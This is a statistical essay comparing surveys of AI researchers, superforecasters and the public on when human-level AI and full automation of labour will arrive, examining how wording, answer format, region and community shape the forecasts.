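The 2023 survey has the largest sample and the most complete figures. The waits by region are the rough estimates from above. The last row shows the spread of individual answers that Adamczewski reports for one question in one format.

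| 2023 | Waits in years | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all occupations | 24 and 93 | 69 | 3.9 |
| Typed dates and typed probabilities, all tasks | 17 and 34 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 2023 survey and 2022 survey, all tasks | 24 and 37 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Studied in Asia and anywhere else, all tasks | about 18 and 29 | 11 | about 1.6 |
| NeurIPS or ICML authors and others, all occupations | about 90 and 96 | 6.3 | about 1.07 |
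| NeurIPS or ICML authors and others, all tasks | about 24 for both | 0.25 | about 1.01 |
| 15th and 85th percentile of typed dates for a 50% chance, all tasks | 7 and 50 | 43 | 7.1 |

In 2023, both wording gaps were larger than every group gap with a published size. The gap between tasks and occupations was about six times the regional gap in years. The format gap exceeded the regional gap by much less, at 17 years against 11, or a ratio of 2.0 against 1.6, and it might not exceed the gap between Asia and North America alone. Grace and colleagues drew a separate curve for each region but printed no dates. If Europeans' forecasts again fell between those of the other two regions, as they did in the 2016 regression, the gap between Asia and North America is wider than 11 years.

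The order of two rows also depends on the unit. The change since 2022 is larger than the regional gap in years (13 against 11) but slightly smaller as a ratio (1.5 against 1.6), because the waits in the regional comparison are shorter. At this level of precision, a year of unusually rapid AI progress shifted the average forecast by about as much as forecasts differ between researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied elsewhere.

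Unlike the other rows, the last row compares individuals who answered the same question in the same format, so neither wording nor a change of date can explain why one researcher answered 7 years and another 50. The spread is even wider for occupations, from 20 years to 200.

The regional gap is a real difference between averages, but a respondent's region is a poor guide to what that person thinks. A rough calculation assumes that the logarithms of the typed dates are approximately normal. A 15th percentile of 7 and an 85th percentile of 50 then imply a standard deviation of about 0.95, and a regional ratio of 1.6, with 39% of people on one side, accounts for about 6% of the variance. A randomly chosen respondent who studied in Asia would give an earlier date than one who studied elsewhere about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 times if there were no regional difference.

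### Averaged curves and medians

Almost all the figures in the 2016 and 2023 tables come from averaged curves. Medians or a regression on individual dates, which describe the typical respondent, are also reasonable. For the 2023 wording gaps, the choice of method makes little difference. Among people who typed dates, the median wait for a 50% chance was 3.5 times as long for all occupations as for all tasks. The medians for HLMI differ between the two answer formats by a factor of 2.0, the same as the averaged curves. By either method, asking about occupations instead of tasks makes more difference than changing the answer format.

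In 2016 the method changes the order:

| Ratio of waits, 2016 | Averaged curves | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations and all tasks | 2.7 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| North America and Asia | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Typed probabilities and typed dates | No published figure | 1.4 to 1.6 |

The range for occupations reflects the two published medians for FAOL, 90 and 100 years. The occupations gap is slightly larger than the regional gap with averaged curves, but smaller with individual answers. The interval for the regional effect runs from 1.9 to 4.3, so the order is uncertain, and the two gaps are best read as about the same size in proportional terms. The format gap is the smallest by either of its estimates.

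Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, as the ESPAI does, but then took the median of the curves' shape and scale parameters instead of averaging the probabilities. They cite evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. For the 2016 answers, the change moved the 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058. In their own 2019 survey, the two methods also gave nearly the same 50% date.

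The methods disagree much more at the ends of the curves. Adamczewski found that a median curve starts below the averaged one and later overtakes it, for both HLMI and FAOL and for all four named jobs, so it spreads the probability over fewer years. A comparison of gaps at the 10% or 90% point would therefore depend heavily on the method. At the 20% point, Adamczewski's rerun of the averaging method gives 2031 for all tasks and 2051 for all occupations, a gap of only 20 years, though the wait for all occupations is still 3.5 times as long. Nobody has published the regional gap at any point except 50%.

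### Region and the choice of milestone

The 2016 paper is the only one with regional figures for occupations. It gives these 50% dates, in years from 2016:

| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
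| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

People who had studied in Asia gave an earlier date than people who had studied in North America for every milestone in the table, but the size of the gap varied. The two groups' answers were within five months of each other for truck drivers, while for retail salespeople the North American group's predicted wait was twice as long. This counts against the idea that people who studied in Asia just type smaller numbers whatever the question, because that habit should have shown up for truck drivers too.

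The comparison with Europe is less consistent. Europeans expected the automation of truck drivers and surgeons to come later than North Americans did, but they gave the earliest date of all for the automation of AI researchers.

Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016. If their regions of study matched those of respondents generally, about 30 had studied in Asia and 25 in North America. People who had studied in Asia put full automation of labor at 104 years and the automation of AI researchers at 109, which is impossible on a strict reading because full automation includes AI researchers. The same people answered both questions, so the contradiction reflects inconsistent answers or rough curve-fitting, and it suggests that a five-year difference in this table is not meaningful.

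Combining the FAOL row with the HLMI forecasts gives the one published case in which two groups answered two wordings of the question about everything:

| 2016 | All tasks | All occupations | Wording gap in years | Wording ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 30 | 104 | 74 | 3.5 |
| Studied in North America | 74 | 169 | 95 | 2.3 |
| Regional gap in years | 44 | 64 | | |
| Regional ratio | 2.5 | 1.6 | | |

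The interaction is 20 years in one direction when measured as a difference, but about a third in the opposite direction when measured as a ratio. Neither is solid evidence, because each occupations cell has only around 30 people. The solid finding is that the people from Asia gave the earlier date in both columns.

The table also shows how a mismatched comparison can reverse a group gap. The Asian forecast for occupations (104 years) is 30 years later than the North American forecast for tasks (74 years). Someone who took those two numbers from separate articles would conclude that researchers who studied in Asia were more sceptical.

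No one appears to have published regional figures for FAOL from the 2022 or 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey could supply them, since it had 774 usable FAOL answers. If the regional mix was the same as among the HLMI respondents, about 300 of those respondents had studied in Asia and 200 in North America, which is eight to ten times as many as in 2016.

### Region and the answer format

There is also no published comparison, for any of the surveys, of the regional gap among people who typed dates with the gap among people who typed probabilities. Anyone could make one. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymized answers and the full questionnaire on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research data. Adamczewski has released the code for the 2023 analysis together with the source data, and the code lets users change the method of averaging. As long as the anonymized file still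 lists each person's region, the test needs only a few steps:

1. Keep the HLMI answers from people who studied in Asia or North America, and sort them by answer format. Random assignment should leave about 312 people from Asia and 207 from North America in each format.
2. Find the wait to a 50% chance in each of the four cells, once by averaging curves and once by taking medians.
3. Divide the North American wait by the Asian wait within each format, and compare the two ratios.
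4. Resample the respondents many times and repeat the calculation, to see how far the ratios could differ by chance.

Similar ratios would mean that the regional gap doesn't depend on how the survey asks for dates. A wider gap among people who typed probabilities would fit the 2016 pattern, in which the question format mattered more for milestones expected later.

Judging by the scatter in the 2016 and 2019 regressions, the test would reliably detect a difference between formats only if the regional ratio in one were 1.5 to 1.8 times the ratio in the other. It would probably detect a difference between a ratio of 2.5 among people who typed probabilities and 1.5 among people who typed dates, but not between 2.0 and 1.7. Adding the much smaller 2022 sample would help only a little.

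## The same question put to different communities

Articles on AI timelines often compare dates from different communities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews predictions from five kinds of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the 2047 date for HLMI with estimates from prediction markets, which fall in the 2030s. These communities have usually answered different questions in different years, so a gap or agreement between their dates means little by itself.

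In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters for an AGI date as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that goes to the same people every month. Their median answer was 2047, the same year that the ESPAI gives for HLMI. It would be easy to report that AI researchers and superforecasters agree, but the two questions differ in almost every respect:

| | HLMI in the ESPAI | AGI in LEAP |
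|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, physical work included | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| Kind of AI | Machines in general | A single system |
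| Availability | Feasible, whether or not anyone uses it | On sale |
| Who decides that it has arrived | Nobody; respondents judge for themselves | More than half of the LEAP panelists |
| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Format | Dates for three probabilities, or probabilities for three dates, at random | A probability that it happens before 2100, then a year |
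| Averaging | Mean of fitted curves | Median answer |
| Date of survey | October 2023 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Result | 2047 | 2047 |

Leaving out physical work, a tenth of the other tasks and most of the cost requirement should make the AGI date earlier. Requiring a product to be on sale, and a majority of panelists to recognise it, should make the date later. A footnote in the institute's own summary also blurs the standard by describing the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

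The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and removing that condition makes them later. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the condition, the chances are 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% at about 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If their spread resembles the experts', their date without the condition is in the mid-2050s, and the exact agreement on 2047 becomes a gap of about eight years. The other rows in the table can't be corrected this way.

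### Conference-goers, roboticists and newspaper readers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups their question about a machine that can do most human professions, using the fixed-probabilities format for all of them.

| Group | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
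| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 |
| Authors among the 100 most cited in AI | 29 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 | 2040 |

The date for the whole sample is the same as the date for the AGI conference attendees, who made up 42% of it. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports that 64% of the AGI attendees completed the survey, compared with 31% of all those invited. The AGI attendees expected to wait about 28 years and the most-cited authors about 38, a ratio of 1.4. This is a matched comparison, but 29 authors are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

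In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to see whether a different community would be more cautious. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and offered four answers. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Because the milestone and the answer format had changed along with the community, the result could not show whether this community was more cautious.

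In early 2017, Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition to survey AI researchers, roboticists, and readers of *The Conversation*, a news website with articles by academics. The AI researchers had published at two leading AI conferences. The roboticists had published at a major robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society.

| Median year | AI researchers (200) | Roboticists (101) | Readers (548) |
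|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% chance | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% chance | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The two expert groups give similar dates, and the readers give earlier ones. The gap between readers and AI researchers grows from 9 years at the 10% point to 22 and then 49 years at the 90% point, but the wait the researchers predict is about twice as long as the readers' at all three points (2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 times). The experts' 90% dates are the least reliable, because the last year they could choose was 2100, followed only by "after 2100" and "never".

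All three groups answered the same questions, but the readers found the survey through an article about a poker program beating top professionals. The article also described a well-known estimate that automation threatened 47% of US jobs. People who click through from such an article are probably more impressed by AI than the average reader, and these readers had just read two reasons to be impressed. They were also well educated and fairly young, so they don't represent the public well.

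Walsh's AI researchers gave forecasts 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did under the same definition. Walsh had expected researchers outside the AGI field to be more cautious. The differences among Müller and Bostrom's own groups support that, but even the most-cited authors they surveyed gave forecasts 11 years earlier than Walsh's researchers did. Walsh's respondents also first judged 70 occupations, one by one, as likely or unlikely to be at risk of automation. If naming jobs leads people to give later forecasts, as it may in the FAOL questions, some of the 21-year difference comes from those occupation questions.

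In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited randomly chosen attendees at two general conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at HLAI, a joint meeting on human-level AI in Prague that included the annual AGI conference. They received 119 complete responses from ICML and IJCAI and 45 from HLAI. The paper's counts give completion rates of 42% for ICML and IJCAI and 38% for HLAI. Its text instead reports 37.5% and 50.6%, which would suggest keener interest at HLAI.

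Each respondent gave dates for five milestones. The team ran a regression on the logarithm of the 50% dates, with conference, job, region of residence and gender as predictors. Converted from natural logarithms, the HLAI coefficients are:

| Milestone | HLAI attendees' wait as a share of the others' | p |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems together do 50% of paid human tasks | 69% | 0.06 |
| Separate systems together do 90% | 51% | 0.002 |
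| One broad system does 90% | 50% | below 0.001 |
| Separate systems together do 99% | 54% | 0.002 |
| One broad system does 99% | 46% | below 0.001 |

Respondents at the AGI-related meeting expected to wait about half as long as the others for anything close to full automation. The gap held across four definitions, so the wording of any one of them is unlikely to explain it. Occupational role made no clear difference to any of the five dates.

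Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because the gap between their 10% and 90% dates was 41% to 57% narrower. That may not be a separate finding, since halving the wait until each date also halves the gap between the dates. For three of the five milestones, the gap shrank by almost exactly the same proportion as the wait.

The whole regression accounts for only 6% to 16% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% dates, so most of the disagreement was between people with the same job and region at the same conference. The regional pattern also differed from the ESPAI's, with people living in Asia giving later dates than people living in North America on all five milestones. However, the paper doesn't test that difference, and residence is not the same as place of study.

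### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, included two questions about timelines. One asked for the year of the first "unified" AI system that could do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to unmask it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The other asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In a post written with Rose Hadshar, the institute reports these medians:

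| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the first such AI system | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

The first question asked for dates and the second for probabilities, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether the gap between the groups persists when the format changes. On the first question, the superforecasters expected the system 38 years after 2022 and the experts 24 years after, a ratio of 1.6. On the second, the Bostrom question, linear interpolation between the published points puts the 50% dates at about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts. These are 55 and 34 years after 2022, again a ratio of 1.6. The two questions also asked about different milestones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

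Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered the date question, and only 12 to 15 experts, five of them AI specialists, answered the Bostrom question. A follow-up survey after the tournament shows how much the small samples matter. It repeated, word for word, a question about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters gave 2.75% in the tournament and 3% afterwards, while the experts' median fell from 16.9% (10 people) to 10% (58 people) and the AI specialists' median fell from 25% (5 people) to 5% (23 people).

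The follow-up also asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Interpolating the tournament answers to 2070, for the forecasters who also took the follow-up, allows a comparison of two groups and two wordings:

| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (interpolated) | 43% | 62% |
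| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor | 13% | 25% |

Changing the definition lowered the superforecasters' figure by 30 points and the experts' by 37, more than the gaps between the groups, which were 19 and 12 points. The definition was not the only difference between the two rows, since fewer people answered the Bostrom question, and the follow-up had no prizes for accuracy and took place around the release of ChatGPT. Still, the superforecasters were the more sceptical group in both rows, and comparing their 43% under one definition with the experts' 25% under the other would wrongly suggest that they were more optimistic.

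### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP is the largest attempt so far to ask several communities identical questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and the first three monthly surveys, from the summer and autumn of 2025. The panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, weighted to match the population.

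| Experts | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy researchers | 119 | Most work at think tanks and research institutes such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI |

Everyone sees the same question, background data and rules for deciding the outcome. Many questions ask for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile instead of a single guess, and accurate forecasters win prizes. But the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44, and the median member of the public 29. Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8.

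Murphy and colleagues compared the experts they invited with those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 14% of the invited experts and 28% of the respondents. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of the respondents. The team reweighted the answers to correct for both, and the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for any difference in views between the lab employees who declined and those who took part.

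The team compared the four expert groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly means faster progress. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 tests, of which 32 showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real differences because the same people answered every question, so the tests are far from independent. The results did not support the common belief that economists doubt AI progress while company staff expect a lot of it.

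With groups this small, that could be a failure to detect real gaps. To judge it, one needs a measure of how far two groups differ, and the team uses Cliff's δ. For experts and the public, it is

δ = P(the expert forecasts faster progress) − P(the member of the public does)

for one randomly chosen person from each group. A δ of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 means that every expert is ahead of every member of the public. The average for experts against the public was 0.16, which means that the expert is ahead about 58 times in 100, ignoring ties. A single test between two groups of 70 people would detect a gap of 0.16 only a little over a third of the time. But if every pair of expert groups had differed that much, well over a hundred of the 408 tests should have been significant instead of 32. The differences between kinds of expert must typically be smaller than the difference between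 experts and the public.

**Experts, superforecasters and the public.** These are the median answers on three questions:

| Forecast | Experts | Middle half of experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% | Not given | 10% |
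| Share of sales of newly approved drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 45% | 15% |

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters expected less than the experts in 26% and more in 4%. The remaining differences were not significant. These percentages partly reflect sample size, because a small gap can be significant with 1,400 people but not with 60. The average δ between experts and superforecasters was about 0.10, not much smaller than the gap between experts and the public.

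A large average gap can also hide changes in which group gives the higher forecast. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of new-drug sales in 2027, while the experts expected only 1.6%. For 2030 the two groups' medians were statistically indistinguishable, and for 2040 the experts' forecast was much higher. Both groups answered the same question, so which one looks more optimistic about AI depends on the forecast year.

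In each row of the table, the middle half of the experts' answers spans a wider range than the gap between any two groups. The same is true of some questions about breakthroughs. A quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it at least 81%.

For all the questions with percentiles, Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in the experts' forecasts into uncertainty within each expert's forecast (49%) and disagreement between experts (51%). Among the public, uncertainty within each forecast accounts for only 37%, so members of the public disagreed more with one another relative to their stated uncertainty. The team gives no matching figure for group membership, but δ allows a rough estimate. If the two groups are the same size and their forecasts follow bell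 curves of equal width, a δ of 0.16 means that group membership explains about 2% of the variation between people. On driverless cars, where experts and superforecasters had a δ of 0.37, it explains about 10%. The same method gives about 6% for region of first degree in the 2023 ESPAI.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. Everyone read the same descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, written in concrete terms such as which freelance software jobs AI could do, so people with different ideas of "advanced AI" were at least responding to the same text. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, and differences between groups were small compared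 with disagreement within them. The samples were small, with 27 people from companies and 24 from policy research. The study also offers little evidence about timelines, because most of the experts' disagreement was about what capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive.

### The panel's AGI dates

LEAP included the AGI question in its eighth survey, in spring 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results on 2 June 2026. Respondents first gave the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen. The two steps let people who doubt that it will ever happen say so.

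| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not given |
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The superforecasters' date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', a small difference compared with the 26 years between the dates by which the median expert gave AGI a 25% and a 75% chance. The institute's summary doesn't break down the AGI dates by type of expert, so the 2050 date doesn't show whether computer scientists and economists still agree when the question is about AGI itself.

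The questions about software tasks use measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert needs. All three groups gave similar answers for the end of 2026 but not for the longer term. The public's two medians imply that this task length would take about seven years to double. METR's published figure doubled from 1.5 hours to 3.1 between the survey's launch on 20 April and 8 May, when METR added a new model. The public may not have known the trend or believed that it would last.

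The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale from 5 to 10 on which credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The wording and respondents were the same, so the averages rose because opinions changed. Over those nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

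### Which gaps survive identical questions

| Communities | Years in which both answered the same question | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference-goers and other AI researchers | 2012–13, 2018 | Persisted; the AGI group expected a shorter wait |
| AI researchers and roboticists | 2017 | Vanished |
| Computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers | 2025 | Mostly vanished |
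| Experts and superforecasters | 2022, 2025, 2026 | Shrank, and may have reversed |
| Experts and the public | 2017, 2024, 2025–26 | Varied, and changed direction |

The best-supported gap is between people who attend meetings about human-level AI and other researchers. It is also the most likely to result from selection, because people who think such machines are near have more reason to attend. Differences by profession get more attention in public debate but were much harder to find.

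The last two rows need more care. In 2022, superforecasters expected a wait 1.6 times as long as the experts did. In 2026, they gave a slightly earlier AGI date than the experts, but the milestones and the experts were different. The summer 2025 and spring 2026 answers on AI's impact are better evidence of convergence because the same people answered the same question both times.

Walsh's readers expected human-level machines to arrive 22 years earlier than AI researchers did. In 2024, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between AI researchers and the public over when AI might have subjective experience. In 2025 and 2026, the public usually expected slower progress than the experts did. Opinion may have shifted as AI improved, but the samples also differed. Walsh's readers had chosen to take a survey about AI and jobs after reading about an AI victory, while LEAP weights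 its public sample to match the US population. The evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Several common comparisons between groups aren't based on asking both groups the same question. For example, Murphy and colleagues contrast AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 with their experts' slower expectations, but they acknowledge that the leaders' claims and the panel's questions can't be compared directly. The panel's closest question, whose interpretation is disputed, asked which scenario the panelists would choose in 2030, and none of the leaders' statements answered that question.

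No published study appears to have put the ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL questions to AI researchers and superforecasters at the same time, or tested either pair of groups in both answer formats. LEAP could do both with its existing panel of 76 computer scientists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who answer monthly. A single survey could ask each person about one milestone in one format. That would leave only about 15 superforecasters per version, enough to detect only a very large difference from the computer scientists, so LEAP would have to pool the formats or ask each person about both milestones a few months apart.

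## What wording-dependent forecasts say about expert opinion

Comparisons between groups can still be valid when wording has a large effect, because the effect cancels out when everyone answers the same question. It doesn't cancel out in a statement such as "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047", so anyone who makes that claim has to decide what to do with the other dates that similar people gave to other versions of the question.

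In the survey's FAQ, Grace puts inconsistent and unreliable predictions first in a list of weaknesses. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues argue that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question change the answers a lot, even the averaged answers are probably not an accurate guide. Adamczewski raises a different possibility in a footnote, writing that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". If it is undefined, the survey has no opinion to measure, whereas an inaccurate forecast can still be one that the forecaster firmly believes.

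### What respondents might have in mind

The wording effects fit at least three accounts of what respondents think. They may hold a definite view that one wording captures better than another. They may hold a vague view, so that several answers seem about right and the wording affects which one they give. Or they may have no view until they are asked, and form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

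The best evidence that researchers hold definite views is that their answers respond to events. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the dates people gave for HLMI moved much earlier. Grace and colleagues tested that shift within the fixed-probabilities format alone and got p = 0.0001, so a change of format can't explain it. In every edition, researchers who studied in Asia have also given earlier HLMI dates than those who studied in North America, which would not obviously happen if respondents were purely improvising. If researchers do have definite views, at least one wording measures them badly. For example, people who misread the FAOL question as being about adoption might have a clear view about feasibility that the HLMI question would have recorded better.

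Vagueness is different from uncertainty. Someone who gives HLMI exactly a 50% chance by 2043 is very uncertain about when it will arrive but has a precise opinion. A vague respondent would accept 2040, 2043 or 2055 equally readily as the 50% date. Vagueness would explain why the two answer formats agreed about truck drivers in 2016 but disagreed about HLMI, since people are probably vaguer about distant events. It also fits the changes in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. The dates for the 32 narrow tasks in both editions came forward by one year on average, while HLMI came forward by 13 years and FAOL by 48. A researcher with a detailed view of how those tasks lead to full automation could still revise the end date by decades after such a small change in the steps, but would need some further reason to do so.

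Some evidence suggests that respondents formed their views on the spot. Only 7.6% had thought about the subject a great deal, yet on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even for the most-skipped question, about the number of years until machines could replace AI researchers, 90% answered. In 2016, the FAOL answers also closely matched the answers about the last job, which came just before, as one would expect if people were working out their views as they went.

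All three could be true of different people, or of one person on different questions, but they lead to different uses of the data. If researchers have definite views, it makes sense to find the better wording and drop the other. If their views are vague, the spread between wordings is a rough measure of how vague they are. If they make up their views on the spot, whoever wrote the questionnaire partly determined the published date.

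Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but if a question's wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, the average shifts too. Surveying another 10,000 researchers would only give a more precise estimate of that shifted average.

### Asking the same person twice

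The published data can't distinguish between these accounts because no respondent answered both versions of a question, not even the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed a second time. The inconsistency is between different groups of respondents, and no individual has had to reconcile it.

The obvious experiment is to ask each person for HLMI dates and, after some unrelated questions, for HLMI probabilities, with the order chosen at random. The survey software could then draw both sets of answers on one chart and point out any conflict, such as a 50% chance within 20 years in one place and 30% in another. Respondents could correct either answer, or say that both seem fine. The three accounts suggest different results:

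| Test | Definite view | Vague view | View made on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show people that their answers conflict | Most correct the same one | They split, or settle in between | They tend to defend whichever answer came first |
| Ask for every year they would accept as the 50% date | A narrow range | A wide range that covers both answers | A range around the answer they have just given |
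| Ask again months later, after different warm-up questions | The corrected answer returns | Another answer from the same wide range | The answer follows the new warm-up questions |

The same design would work for tasks and occupations, and it might reveal more there. A person who gives 2045 for all tasks and 2110 for all occupations could explain the difference. They might say they forgot about surgeons when answering the HLMI question, which would be a reason to doubt that answer, or that they took the FAOL question to be about layoffs, which would be a reason to doubt that one. Grace's team already tests new questions by asking people to think aloud as they take the survey, so this would mostly mean showing those people both versions.

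A weaker check, which needs no new survey, is to measure the format gap among respondents to the 2023 survey who had already thought a great deal about timing. If they were spread evenly through the sample, about 130 of them answered the HLMI question, or 65 in each format. The gap in their average 20-year probability would then have a standard error of around six percentage points. The gap among all respondents is more than 15 points, so this group would be just large enough to show whether it disappears. These respondents may differ from other researchers in many ways, but a gap of the usual size among them would be hard to explain by improvisation alone.

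### Pooling the two questions

To reconcile the conflicting dates, Adamczewski proposes pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers and taking the median of the individual curves at each date. The proposal also replaces the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, which makes little difference to the combined forecast. Far more people answered the HLMI question, so their answers would have made up 69% of the pool. Adamczewski therefore resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

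| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The middle row is Adamczewski's rerun of the original method. The published 50% date for occupations is 2116.)

The pooled wait of 50 years is about twice the wait for tasks and a little over half the wait for occupations, which looks like a reasonable compromise. But the pooled 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. Pooling alone can't cause this, since the date for a mixture of two groups should fall between the dates for each. The cause is the switch to medians, which don't reflect how extreme the sceptics are. The pooled forecast therefore looks more certain than the separate ones, with 55 years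 between its 20% and 80% dates against 79 for tasks alone, even though it combines two groups that disagree more with each other than they do internally.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that medians are an improvement, and chose them partly for convenience. A well-known alternative, averaging the odds instead of the probabilities, gives extreme answers more weight, but it fails whenever anyone's curve reaches 0% or 100%, and many do. Adamczewski has moderate confidence in pooling tasks and occupations, and very high confidence in a modest change, shading the middle half of respondents on the chart. For 2048 that band runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%.

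The argument for a single headline date rests on how readers use the two dates. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Seven articles is a tiny sample, but the imbalance is believable, and it means that people have mostly quoted the earlier date when both were published side by side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes both, leading with 2047, but wrongly describes the FAOL date as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. The question told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. That description would lead readers to think the gap between the two dates is easily explained.

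Grace's team pools the two answer formats but keeps tasks and occupations apart. Adamczewski objects that anyone who refuses on principle to merge conflicting answers should also publish the formats separately. A fair reply is that pooling the formats is less risky, because they ask about the same event in the same words, while nobody knows whether respondents take tasks and occupations to be the same. But this only partly answers the objection, because the team reports the format gap for HLMI in one sentence of the text and uses the pooled number in the abstract, the charts and the headline.

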